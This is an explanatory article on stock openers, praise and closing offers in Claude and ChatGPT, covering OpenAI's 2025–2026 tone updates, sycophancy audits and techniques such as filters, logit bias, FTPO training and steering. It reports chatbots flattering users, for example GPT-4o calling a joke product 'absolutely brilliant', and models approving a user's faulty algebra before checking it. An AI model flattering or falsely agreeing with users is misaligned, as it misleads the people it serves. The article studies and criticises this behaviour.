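In 2025, the best-known complaint about Claude was about a different phrase. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, found that it kept replying "You're absolutely right!" In July, one of them filed a bug report saying that Claude used the phrase about everything. In the user's example, Claude asked whether to remove some unnecessary code, and the user answered "Yes please." Claude replied that the user was absolutely right, although the user hadn't claimed anything.

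This doesn't prove that the praise rule, which Anthropic had introduced two months earlier, had failed. The rule was in the system prompt for the Claude apps, and Claude Code has its own prompt, which Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish. The rule also doesn't clearly cover "You're absolutely right!", because it concerned praise for a question, idea or observation, and the phrase affirms the user's judgment.

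Anthropic had included a more relevant instruction in the May 2025 prompt for the apps. If a user said Claude had made a mistake, Claude was to think the issue through before acknowledging it. This addresses the main risk of an agreement opener, that Claude accepts a mistaken correction. In January 2026, Anthropic added a related rule to the prompt for Opus 4.5, telling Claude to own its mistakes without excessive apology or "self-abasement".

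The opener is probably more common in programming, because programmers correct an assistant all the time. They might point out that a function has the wrong name, a test is failing, or Claude edited the wrong file. The user is often right, so an acknowledgment is reasonable, even if "absolutely" adds nothing. The complaints don't show what share of replies opened this way, or how many of those openers were as empty as the reply to "Yes please".

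### The same model with and without the prompt

The most direct way to test whether an instruction works is to send the same messages to one model with and without it. Outsiders can do this with Claude because the API lets them leave out the system prompt or paste in the text Anthropic has published.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison in its safety testing of Opus 5. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt, in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic credited the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt. This is decent evidence that Claude's prompts affect its behaviour, though declining a dangerous request is a different task from avoiding a stock phrase.

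Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often Claude uses stock phrases with and without Anthropic's system prompt. In the blog post on teaser endings, three Claude models without a system prompt offered more work in 16% to 18% of replies. Showing whether Anthropic's prompt reduces or increases these closing offers would require asking the same models the same questions with the prompt in place.

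A good experiment on the praise rule would need three conditions:

- Sonnet 4 with no system prompt.
- Sonnet 4 with the full prompt from May 2025.
- Sonnet 4 with the same prompt minus the rule about praise.

The difference between the second and third conditions would be the effect of the rule itself. Comparing only the first two would mix the rule's effect with that of the rest of the prompt, which also tells Claude to be warm in casual conversations and brief with simple questions. The experiment wouldn't need to be large. If the rule cut praise openers from 15% of replies to 10%, about 700 independent replies in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

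Old conversations could provide a rougher test. Most changes to the prompts came with a new model, so either could have caused a difference in the replies. But between 22 October and 22 November 2024, Anthropic revised the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing the model's version number. The October prompt told Claude to give a concise answer and offer to elaborate, and the November one dropped the instruction to offer. If closing offers in the app then became less common, the revised prompt would be a likely cause. Anthropic changed other lines too, including its rules on bullet points, so this would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

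One of Willison's tests suggests what prompts can and can't do. The prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example answer to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. In the example, Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request, it reproduced the example answer almost word for word. It then added a closing offer, which wasn't in the example, to put in the boy's name or age or change the colours to match the party theme.

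The prompt evidently determined most of the wording, but the offer must have come from training or from instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The offer was fairly useful, since a birthday banner normally has a name on it. This was a single reply, so it can't establish how often Claude adds such endings.

### Anthropic's sycophancy audits

Anthropic measures sycophancy in its models, but this measurement can't show whether Claude's use of stock openers changed. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports average sycophancy scores of 1.77 for Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each average comes from about 4,000 investigations.

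The gap of 0.17 is small but probably not due to chance. Even if every investigation scored either 1 or 10, which would make an average of 1.77 vary most between samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 0.10 if the investigations were independent. If many used variations on the same scenario, the true margin would be wider.

The averages don't show what kind of improvement it was. Opus 5 would average 1.77 if 77% of its investigations scored 2 and the rest scored 1, meaning mild sycophancy was very common. It would get the same average if about 9% scored 10 and the rest scored 1, meaning it was usually fine but occasionally severely sycophantic.

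The scores are even weaker evidence about openers. The card's definition of sycophancy includes excessive contrition, so a model could improve its score by apologising less while praising users as much as before. A model that opened every reply with "Great question!" but corrected every mistake might also score well, because its answers would be sound and a judge might overlook a brief compliment. "Certainly!" wouldn't count as sycophancy, since it neither praises the user nor agrees with a claim.

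The audit also compares two models that Anthropic trained differently, so a lower score for Opus 5.5 could reflect better training rather than any line in a system prompt. To show whether the openers had become rarer, Anthropic would have to publish the share of replies that contain them for each model, with and without the prompt.

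## How did ChatGPT's openers and closers change after OpenAI's updates?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone several times between April 2025 and December 2026, but its announcements didn't include counts of openers or closing offers. In April 2025 it released a version that flattered people far too much, and withdrew it within days. That August it released a more reserved model, then restored some short compliments about a week later. Its 2026 updates dealt mostly with unwanted reassurance, teaser endings and unnecessary questions.

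| Date | Model | Change OpenAI announced | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | "Subtle changes" that made it more proactive | Description |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Less effusive agreement | Sycophancy test |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Touches such as "Good question" | Description and an unpublished sycophancy test |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer default tone | Sample replies |
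| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." | Sample replies |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser endings | Description |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer unnecessary follow-up questions | Description |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrections when agreeing wouldn't be useful | Description |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Less "overly flattering language" | Description |

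### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI said the April update improved GPT-4o's memory and its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and would make it better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Users soon found that it praised almost anything. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, Willison quotes its reply to a Reddit user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The reply began "Honestly? This is absolutely brilliant" and continued in that style for several paragraphs, so deleting the opener would have left most of the flattery in place.

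In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. It trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

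Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse which replies training favors, even if the signals themselves stay the same. For example, if a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on the thumbs signal, training favors the flattering reply when the two signals have equal weight, but the plain one when the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main signal.

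- With weights of 90% and 10%, flattery has a net score of 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.30.
- With weights of 50% and 50%, it has a net score of 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.10.

In the earlier calculation of how preferences become habits, with β = 0.1, an opener that appeared in 20% of replies fell to about 1% with an advantage of −0.3 and rose to 40% with an advantage of +0.1. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate how a useful signal can do harm when it is weighted too heavily.

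Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and tried the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' doubts and released the update.

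Usage figures apparently contributed to that decision. The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that users who tried this version were more likely to come back daily, but staff found it too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's account is less specific, but it lists "usage patterns" among the results it compares in such trials, alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. The staff's impression is also the best sign that the update changed how replies ended as well as how much they praised users. Nobody has published how many replies ended with an offer before and after the update.

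A short trial can easily miss this kind of fault. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give the first "absolutely brilliant" a thumbs-up and be tired of the phrase by the twentieth, but the earlier ratings will already have counted in its favour.

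### The emergency change to the system prompt

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, but Willison compared copies that someone had extracted before and after the change. In the earlier prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". In the replacement, OpenAI told it to be direct, to engage "warmly yet honestly", and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

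OpenAI confirmed that the old prompt's line about the user's vibe didn't cause the problem, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. Willison, who had at first blamed the line, added both points in a correction. The old prompt also asked for "authentic conversation" and "genuine curiosity". Anthropic's prompts for Claude made similar requests, and Claude had no comparable episode that month.

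The replacement wording would still allow some praise openers. "Good question" is grounded if the question is good, so a model could follow the instruction and still compliment the cook who asked about altitude and eggs. It would be hard to tell how well the instruction worked, because the new prompt was used with the faulty model for only a day or two. OpenAI wrote that the new prompt had relieved much of the negative impact, but published no comparison of replies.

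After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised fuller release notes, since it had said little about the April change because it expected the change to be subtle. Those notes now make up most of the public record of ChatGPT's tone.

### GPT-5 and the return of "Good question"

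OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and described it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. The company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test with prompts designed to provoke them. Because the test measured sycophancy in general, the drop doesn't show how much ChatGPT's openers changed.

Many users disliked the result. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, and Willison, in *32 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, found that this was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged complaints that GPT-5 felt "colder", according to Asianet Newsable. These complaints don't show that people missed the compliments in particular, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and some users had simply lost a model they were used to.

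About a week after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI changed the model's tone. In its announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". It also said its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy over the previous personality. This is the clearest case of a developer adding a praise opener deliberately, rather than one emerging by accident from training.

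Both parts of the announcement could be true, because a model can say "Good question" and then answer honestly. OpenAI could have added the phrase to millions of replies without changing the score, so a steady score isn't evidence that the phrase stayed rare.

"No rise" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many replies OpenAI tested. Suppose it had compared 1,000 replies from each version, and 6% of the first version's replies were sycophantic. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points, so a real increase from 6% to 7% could easily have gone unnoticed.

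Whether the new touches were "genuine" depends on how selectively the model used them. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before. This is one person's impression, and the developer wasn't sure whether the change applied outside ChatGPT. Altman said he much preferred the warmer version, but that the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style.

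### Warmer openers and a choice of personalities

OpenAI continued in the same direction that November. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), introduced a model that was warmer by default and included sample replies from the old and new models. When a user asks for relaxation tips, GPT-5 begins with a plain sentence introducing the list. GPT-5.1 Instant, the version for everyday use, begins "I've got you, Ron" and tells him that his stress is normal given everything going on in his life lately. When asked to explain two baseball statistics, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version for harder problems, opens with "Nice, nerd stat time".

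A search for "Great question!" would find nothing in these replies, although both openers serve some of the same purposes. They are also more specific than the old compliments, since one includes the user's name and the other at least refers to the subject. Whether they are stock frames depends on how often users see them. "I've got you" followed by a name could become as tiresome as "Certainly!", but a check based on a 2024 phrase list would miss it and count its spread as an improvement.

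After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), the first presets included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed Listener as Friendly and Robot as Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. It also began testing finer controls over how concise, warm and easy to scan replies are, and how often they contain emoji.

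None of those controls was specifically for openers or closing offers. A user who chose Efficient, which OpenAI describes as "concise and plain", would presumably see fewer of both, but OpenAI published no figures for the presets. The presets also complicate any later count, because people using the same model may have chosen different ones. If, for example, 20% of replies opened with praise under Friendly and 2% under Efficient, the average for ChatGPT could change as users switched between them, even if the model stayed the same.

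### Did the closing offers stop?

OpenAI seems to have tried to stop closing offers when it released GPT-5. In a system prompt users extracted that August, it told the model not to end replies with opt-in questions, to avoid phrases such as "would you like me to", and to ask any necessary clarifying question at the start. As with the other leaked prompts, outsiders can't confirm that the text was complete or find out how long OpenAI used it.

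The offers continued anyway, including in several sample replies in OpenAI's own announcements. In the November 2025 post, GPT-5's list of relaxation tips ends with "Would you like me to do that?", and GPT-5.1 Instant's ends with an offer that begins "Would you like me to tailor". If the leaked instruction was genuine, it wasn't working, OpenAI had dropped it by then, or OpenAI produced the samples without it.

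In another sample from the same post, GPT-5 makes a closing offer even though it breaks the user's word limit. The user tells each model to answer everything in six words, then asks where to travel in the summer. GPT-5 suggests Japan in exactly six words, but then keeps going and ends with a nine-word question, "Want suggestions for specific cities in Japan (or elsewhere)?" GPT-5.1 Instant lists five countries in a six-word sentence and makes no closing offer. OpenAI included the example to show that the new model followed instructions better.

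The table counts the replies in four of OpenAI's announcements that end by inviting another message, whether with an offer or a question.

| Announcement | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5: 4 of 6 | GPT-5.1: 2 of 6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 3 of 4 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 3 of 4 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0 of 2 | GPT-5.5 Instant: 0 of 2 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: 0 of 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 2 |

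These numbers are far too small to show a trend, and OpenAI selected the replies to show off its models. GPT-5.3 Instant's replies contain three closing offers in one announcement and none in the next, probably more because of the questions than any change to the model. But a company is unlikely to advertise a model with replies it thinks end badly, so OpenAI evidently considered many closing offers acceptable, even after it had apparently told GPT-5 to avoid them.

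ChatGPT's settings include a switch for follow-up suggestions, but it appears to control the suggested messages that the app displays for users to click, not the sentences the model writes. That would explain why some users who hoped to stop the offers could turn the switch off and still be asked "Would you like me to...?" The user who complained on the forum about GPT-5.6 wanted a setting that reliably stopped all such offers, which suggests that the problem remained in the second half of 2026.

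In October 2026, OpenAI began testing "composer predictions" in Codex, its tool for programmers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. After Codex replies, a suggestion for the user's next message may appear in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept it, and can switch the feature off. The suggestion does much the same job as a closing offer, but it isn't part of the reply and disappears if the user starts typing. OpenAI had not announced the feature for ordinary chats by the end of that month.

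### From reassurance to teasers

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational, but less than three weeks later it updated the model again to be "more measured and grounded in tone". The second update also reached the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't apply, so OpenAI must have changed the model itself.

In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, OpenAI promised to cut back on another kind of opener, such as "Stop. Take a breath." It admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about how users felt. Less than four months earlier, it had advertised GPT-5.1's more empathetic tone with a reply that ended "Take a breath. You're good." to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting.

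OpenAI illustrated the March change with the example of a user asking why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant leaves out this unnecessary statement and starts with the answer.

The new reply drops the phrase "you're not broken" but keeps most of the reassurance. Its first sentence says that smart, attractive people also struggle with dating in the city, usually not because something is wrong with them. A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the reply also tells the user that this isn't a personal failure. Judged by a search for the old phrase, the change was a complete success, but a reader who had found the reassurance presumptuous would probably notice less difference.

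The same announcement contains a reply with a teaser ending. GPT-5.3 Instant's long answer to a question about the most important signing of the baseball off-season ends with an offer to explain why the off-season "felt quieter than expected". The answer calls this an interesting signal about the sport's next phase but leaves out what it signals. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer ends in a similar way, so this kind of ending was not entirely new.

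OpenAI addressed it 13 days later, in a note of 16 March that said follow-ups would have a better tone and less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". But "If you want" can also introduce an ordinary offer, such as "If you want, I can turn this recipe into a shopping list", which withholds nothing and may be useful. If OpenAI trained the model to avoid the words themselves, ordinary offers should have become rarer too, but if it targeted only withheld information, "If you want" could have stayed as common as before.

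OpenAI didn't say whether it had changed the model or the system prompt. The blog post on teaser endings argued that the system prompt had changed, partly because the teasers disappeared from several ChatGPT models at about the same time, whereas OpenAI's note mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also didn't report how common the teasers had been or how many remained.

### Shorter answers and fewer questions

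In May, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions" and uses fewer gratuitous emoji. This is OpenAI's most direct statement about questions at the end of replies, but the company didn't give a figure or explain how it decided which questions were unnecessary.

The closest available figure measures reply length rather than openers or closers. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that the new model used roughly 30.2% fewer words, but it isn't clear whether this was an average over many replies. If it was, and the model made as many closing offers per reply as before, it would make about 43% more of them per thousand words.

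In one sample in the May announcement, both models open by wrongly approving a user's algebra. The user uploads a page of working that contains an error and asks "look okay?" GPT-5.3 Instant begins by calling it "clean and correct", and GPT-5.5 Instant begins "Yes - this is correct." Both then substitute the user's answer into the original equation and find that it doesn't work. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the faulty step and solves the equation correctly.

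OpenAI reasonably preferred the second reply because the model recovered from its mistake. But a student who read only the first line would have handed in the wrong answer. Both models opened with the verdict the user had asked for, before checking it.

In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more focused answers and "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but it gave no example of such a correction. It reported that replies with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. This isn't a measurement of sycophancy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of its own may still accept a user's.

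The sample reply in that post shows a closing offer that might be worth including. A cyclist asks whether they can ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.6 Sol tells them to expect wind but no rain, then offers to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appears, ending with "Want me to?" The cyclist may not have known that ChatGPT could do this, and the offer takes only a few seconds to read. When the cyclist ignores it and gives a departure time, the model, unlike the Chorus workers, answers without asking again.

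OpenAI gave precise figures for factual errors in its announcements of March, May and August 2026, but none for stock phrases. In March it explained that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". That is true of whether a reply feels patronising, but much less true of stock phrases, because a short program can check whether a reply begins with "Good question" or ends with "Would you like me to".

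### GPT-6

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began introducing GPT-6 in ordinary chats. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans got GPT-6 Sol, while users on the free and cheaper Go plans got GPT-6 Luna. Both models can start answering while they are still working and add more findings without another prompt, which removes one reason for closing offers. OpenAI didn't report whether offers became less common.

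Some of the flattery had evidently remained or returned. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's notes on an independent site, includes an update from 29 October that makes GPT-6 more concise and reduces "overly flattering language". The update applies to Free and Go users and to people who aren't signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changes only the model they are switched to when they run out of GPT-6 messages.

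The note gives no reason for the difference. GPT-6 Luna may have flattered people more than Sol did, or OpenAI may have wanted to try the change on one group first. Since the end of October, how much ChatGPT praises users may depend on whether they have a paid plan.

On the same day, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, so the rules on clichés and follow-up questions in the October 2025 version may no longer be in force in that form. Further notes up to 24 November list no more changes to openers or closing offers.

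### What a before-and-after count would need

The existing independent figures don't track ChatGPT across updates. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excessive praise in GPT-5.4 but didn't measure it in earlier models. The blog post on teaser endings counted closing offers in several OpenAI models, but these were different kinds of model, tested at one time and without ChatGPT's system prompt. The Washington Post's collection of shared chats could be compared with similar chats from a later period if someone gathered them.

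Researchers can no longer test some of the earlier versions in ChatGPT, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o there in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March. GPT-4o was still available in the API at that point, but a test there would leave out ChatGPT's system prompt, which OpenAI used to make some of these changes. For most of the period, researchers would have to rely on old saved conversations.

The October 2026 update allows the best comparison, because it changed the main model on the free plan but not on the paid plans. Suppose praise openers fell from 12% to 7% of replies on the free plan between mid-October and mid-November, and from 9% to 8% on the paid plans. The 1-point fall on the paid plans can't be due to the update, and might come from a change in what people were asking about. Subtracting it from the 5-point fall on the free plan leaves an estimated effect of 4 points.

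That estimate assumes that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is uncertain because the groups use different models and probably ask different questions. A researcher would also have to know which plan each conversation came from and leave out paying users who had reached their message limit. OpenAI has that information, but a shared chat wouldn't normally show it.

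## How can the phrases be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can remove a particular phrase almost completely, but the habit behind it is harder to remove, because a model that can't write "Certainly!" can still write "Of course!" The methods range from adding a line to the prompt, which anyone can do, to retraining the model or altering its activations, which requires access to its internal settings. None of these methods reliably stops a chatbot from agreeing with a mistake.

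Most of the measurements come from creative writing, one-word answers and small open models, so they are more useful for understanding how each method works than for predicting how many openers it would remove from ChatGPT or Claude.

### Asking the model to stop

A user can add "Don't praise my questions" to a chatbot's custom instructions, and a developer can put the same line in the system prompt. Such instructions take almost no effort to add and can cover openers, offers and praise in any wording, but they don't always work.

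In *Do you even have a system prompt?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, users compared the instructions they give chatbots and shared their impressions of the results, without counts. One thought instructions worked well for tone, including curbing praise for "thoughtful" requests, but found that asking for more criticism produced only a show of it. Another told Claude that it had overused "the key insight" and "fascinating", and said it then dropped several other mannerisms too.

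Naming a phrase in order to forbid it can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". The model broke the ban in 5% of replies when it would otherwise have used the word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would have used it at least 80% of the time. If p is the word's probability without the ban, the fitted curve is:

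**chance of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76p))**

That gives a failure rate of 17% for a word the model would use half the time, and 39% for one it would use 90% of the time. The ban usually helped, but it was least reliable for the words the model was most likely to use. Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and 13% of those where it worked. This happened most often with words the model was unlikely to use anyway, which is a reason not to add openers the model rarely writes to a list of forbidden ones.

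Stock openers should be easier to ban than the word "Paris" in an answer about France's capital, because a reply can begin in many other ways. Rana suggests that instructions which avoid the forbidden word might work better, but didn't test any. Nobody seems to have directly compared "Don't open with 'Certainly!'" with "Begin with the answer". The second also rules out openers the developer hasn't thought of, which is an advantage even if naming the banned phrase does no harm.

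### Instructions fade in long conversations

A rule about openings has to be followed in every reply, and models follow such rules less well as a conversation goes on. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) includes a case where the user asked for every reply to begin with the letter r. The model complied in its first reply but not in its fourth or tenth. A modified system that put the instruction back into each prompt also failed in the fourth reply but complied in the tenth.

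That is a single conversation, but larger tests are consistent with it. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed models through 50 turns and found that they got steadily worse at following instructions, even when the user set just one rule at the start. When users added or replaced rules, performance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and other work in which they eventually returned to their default style, which for many chatbots includes the stock phrases.

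One possible explanation is that the instruction makes up less and less of the text the model is processing. If the instruction bans a named phrase, the text that follows may also weaken the ban. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention something immediately made the idea more accessible, and that longer or related text afterwards strengthened the effect.

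A model doesn't necessarily lose information during a long conversation. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o kept track of 12 facts for at least 140 turns of a noisy conversation, and a DeepSeek model did so for 200. But those facts stayed in view throughout the conversation, and recalling a fact when asked is easier than applying a style rule unprompted in every reply.

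Reminders help when a model drifts from its usual manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long programming sessions, and some drifted. An exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted before the next task, moved all of them back towards their usual manner, and repeating the instruction text worked as well on the same test. A reminder meant to keep out stock phrases should repeat the actual rule, because an assistant's usual manner may include those phrases.

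### Deleting the first or last sentence

A filter removes a stock opener after the model has written it. The filter holds back the first sentence, compares it with a list of openers, and deletes it if it matches. The comparison is necessary because some replies begin with the answer, such as "A large egg needs about eleven minutes."

Filtering the end of a reply is slower. Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, and a filter can't identify the last sentence until the reply stops. It therefore has to hold back each sentence until the next one begins.

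Filters are reliable for exact phrases and work with any model, but they leave the rest of the reply unchanged. If the model writes "You're absolutely right! The eggs will cook faster up there", removing the first sentence still leaves the false claim about the eggs. The program should also delete the opener from the conversation history so that the model doesn't imitate it.

Some developers have the model generate a new reply instead of cutting the sentence with the stock phrase. This can produce a more natural reply, but it takes longer, and the new reply may contain a different stock phrase.

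### Blocking words as the model writes

Before a model chooses each token, it scores every candidate. A developer can lower the scores of chosen tokens, a technique called logit bias. Subtracting 100 from a token's score effectively bans it. Subtracting 2 multiplies its odds by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so an opener with a 40% chance would fall to about 8%.

This method acts on tokens, and many phrases share a first token. To block "Great question!", the developer would have to block "Great", which would also affect "Great Britain". Closing offers are even harder to block because they begin with common words such as "Would", "Let" and "If".

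Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, avoid most of this by waiting for the whole phrase. Applied to an opener, their method works like this:

1. The model writes "Great question!"
2. The program recognises the banned phrase and goes back to the position of "Great".
3. It lowers the probability of "Great" at that position only.
4. It discards very unlikely candidates, and the model chooses again.

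The program multiplies the word's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the penalty, between 0 and 1. At s = 0.2, this divides the probability by 100, which is usually enough to avoid the word if there are good alternatives but still allows it when there are none. In one example, a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99. The penalty reduces this to 0.0099, but "Tapestry" remains the most likely word because the next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005.

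At a strength of s = 0.4, the program removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the user asked for them, so a user could still request a play with a butler who says "Certainly!" At full strength it removed all of them, and a language model scored the writing slightly higher than before. With 8,000 banned patterns, simple token bans reduced that score from 68 to 28 out of 100.

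Backtracking slowed the system, which generated 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% less with 8,000. A list of twenty openers should slow it far less, since the program would rarely have to go back more than a few words. A chatbot would still have to delay its display slightly, or users would see "Great question!" appear and vanish.

### What replaces a banned phrase

Suppose a chatbot starts 70% of its replies with one of three compliance openers. If a program bans one and the other openings keep their relative frequencies, the results are:

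| Start of the reply | No ban | Ban on "Certainly!" | Ban on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly!" | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Of course!" | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| "Absolutely!" | 10% | 17% | 0% |
| The answer | 30% | 50% | 100% |

The first ban eliminates "Certainly!", which had opened 40% of replies, but the share of replies that begin with any compliance opener falls only from 70% to 50%. A developer who counted only the banned word would overestimate the ban's effect.

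Banning stock openers, affirmations and closing offers makes every reply start with the answer, but the next sentence can still flatter the user, as in "A large egg needs about eleven minutes. You're smart to check first!" A search of first sentences would miss this. Searching the whole reply for praise would find it, but might also flag a specific, deserved compliment on a student's proof.

Paech and colleagues run their process at least twice, because new overused phrases can emerge once the first set is gone. They also cite a study in which models responded to bans by using small spelling changes or related word forms.

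### Training the phrase out

A developer can also train the model to avoid these phrases. The simplest training data is pairs of replies that differ only in that one begins with "Certainly!", with the other marked as better. After enough pairs, the model should use the opener less often without any instruction or filter. Unlike a filter, training adds no delay, and it works in other companies' products built on the same model.

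Paech and colleagues train on a single token instead. They stop a reply just before a banned phrase, then mark the phrase's first token as worse and several alternatives as better. In one example, the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to add "Elara", a name it uses constantly. Training makes "Nadia", "Freya" and other names more likely. Their method, FTPO, stops favouring the alternatives once they are far enough ahead of the banned token, and penalises changes to other tokens.

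They compared it with DPO, a common way of training directly on comparisons, using the same single-token pairs and the open model Gemma 3 12B:

| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (0–100) | Vocabulary diversity (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
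| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO removed fewer phrases than FTPO and did more damage, so the choice of training method evidently matters. FTPO was less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it cut the patterns by 66%, because the researchers had to limit the training to avoid degrading the model. They tested neither method on chatbot openers, but removing twenty phrases would probably do less harm than removing 8,000.

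Training can also replace one stock phrase with another. FTPO takes its alternatives from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. For "Certainly!", those might well include the first words of "Of course!" and "Absolutely!", so a developer would have to ban the whole group or choose the alternatives by hand. Further preference training could bring the opener back if the raters still favoured it.

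### Changing the model's activations

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated praise from false agreement by steering, or changing a model's activations while it writes. A developer could make a phrase less likely in the same way, by subtracting the direction associated with that phrase from the activations.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on 150 behaviours, using 50 prompts and three small models. The behaviours included opening with approval of the user's question, such as "That's a great question!", opening with "Of course", ending with "Let me know if you have any questions", and asking a clarifying question. A language model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour and still answered the prompt.

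The paper doesn't report a separate result for approving of the question, which belongs to a group of 50 surface features that also includes emoji and bullet points. Steering succeeded in 7% to 15% of attempts for that group, depending on the model and method, compared with 13% to 30% for broader features of style such as formality. These averages seem to include settings far too weak to produce the behaviour and settings so strong that they made the reply incoherent.

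The experiment tried to add these phrases, so its success rates don't show how well steering would remove them. Removal might be easier, since any reply without the phrase would count as a success. But the results suggest that steering with a single direction doesn't control exact wording well, and the best strength varied with the behaviour and the prompt. Outsiders also can't steer models such as ChatGPT and Claude this way, because the method requires access to the activations.

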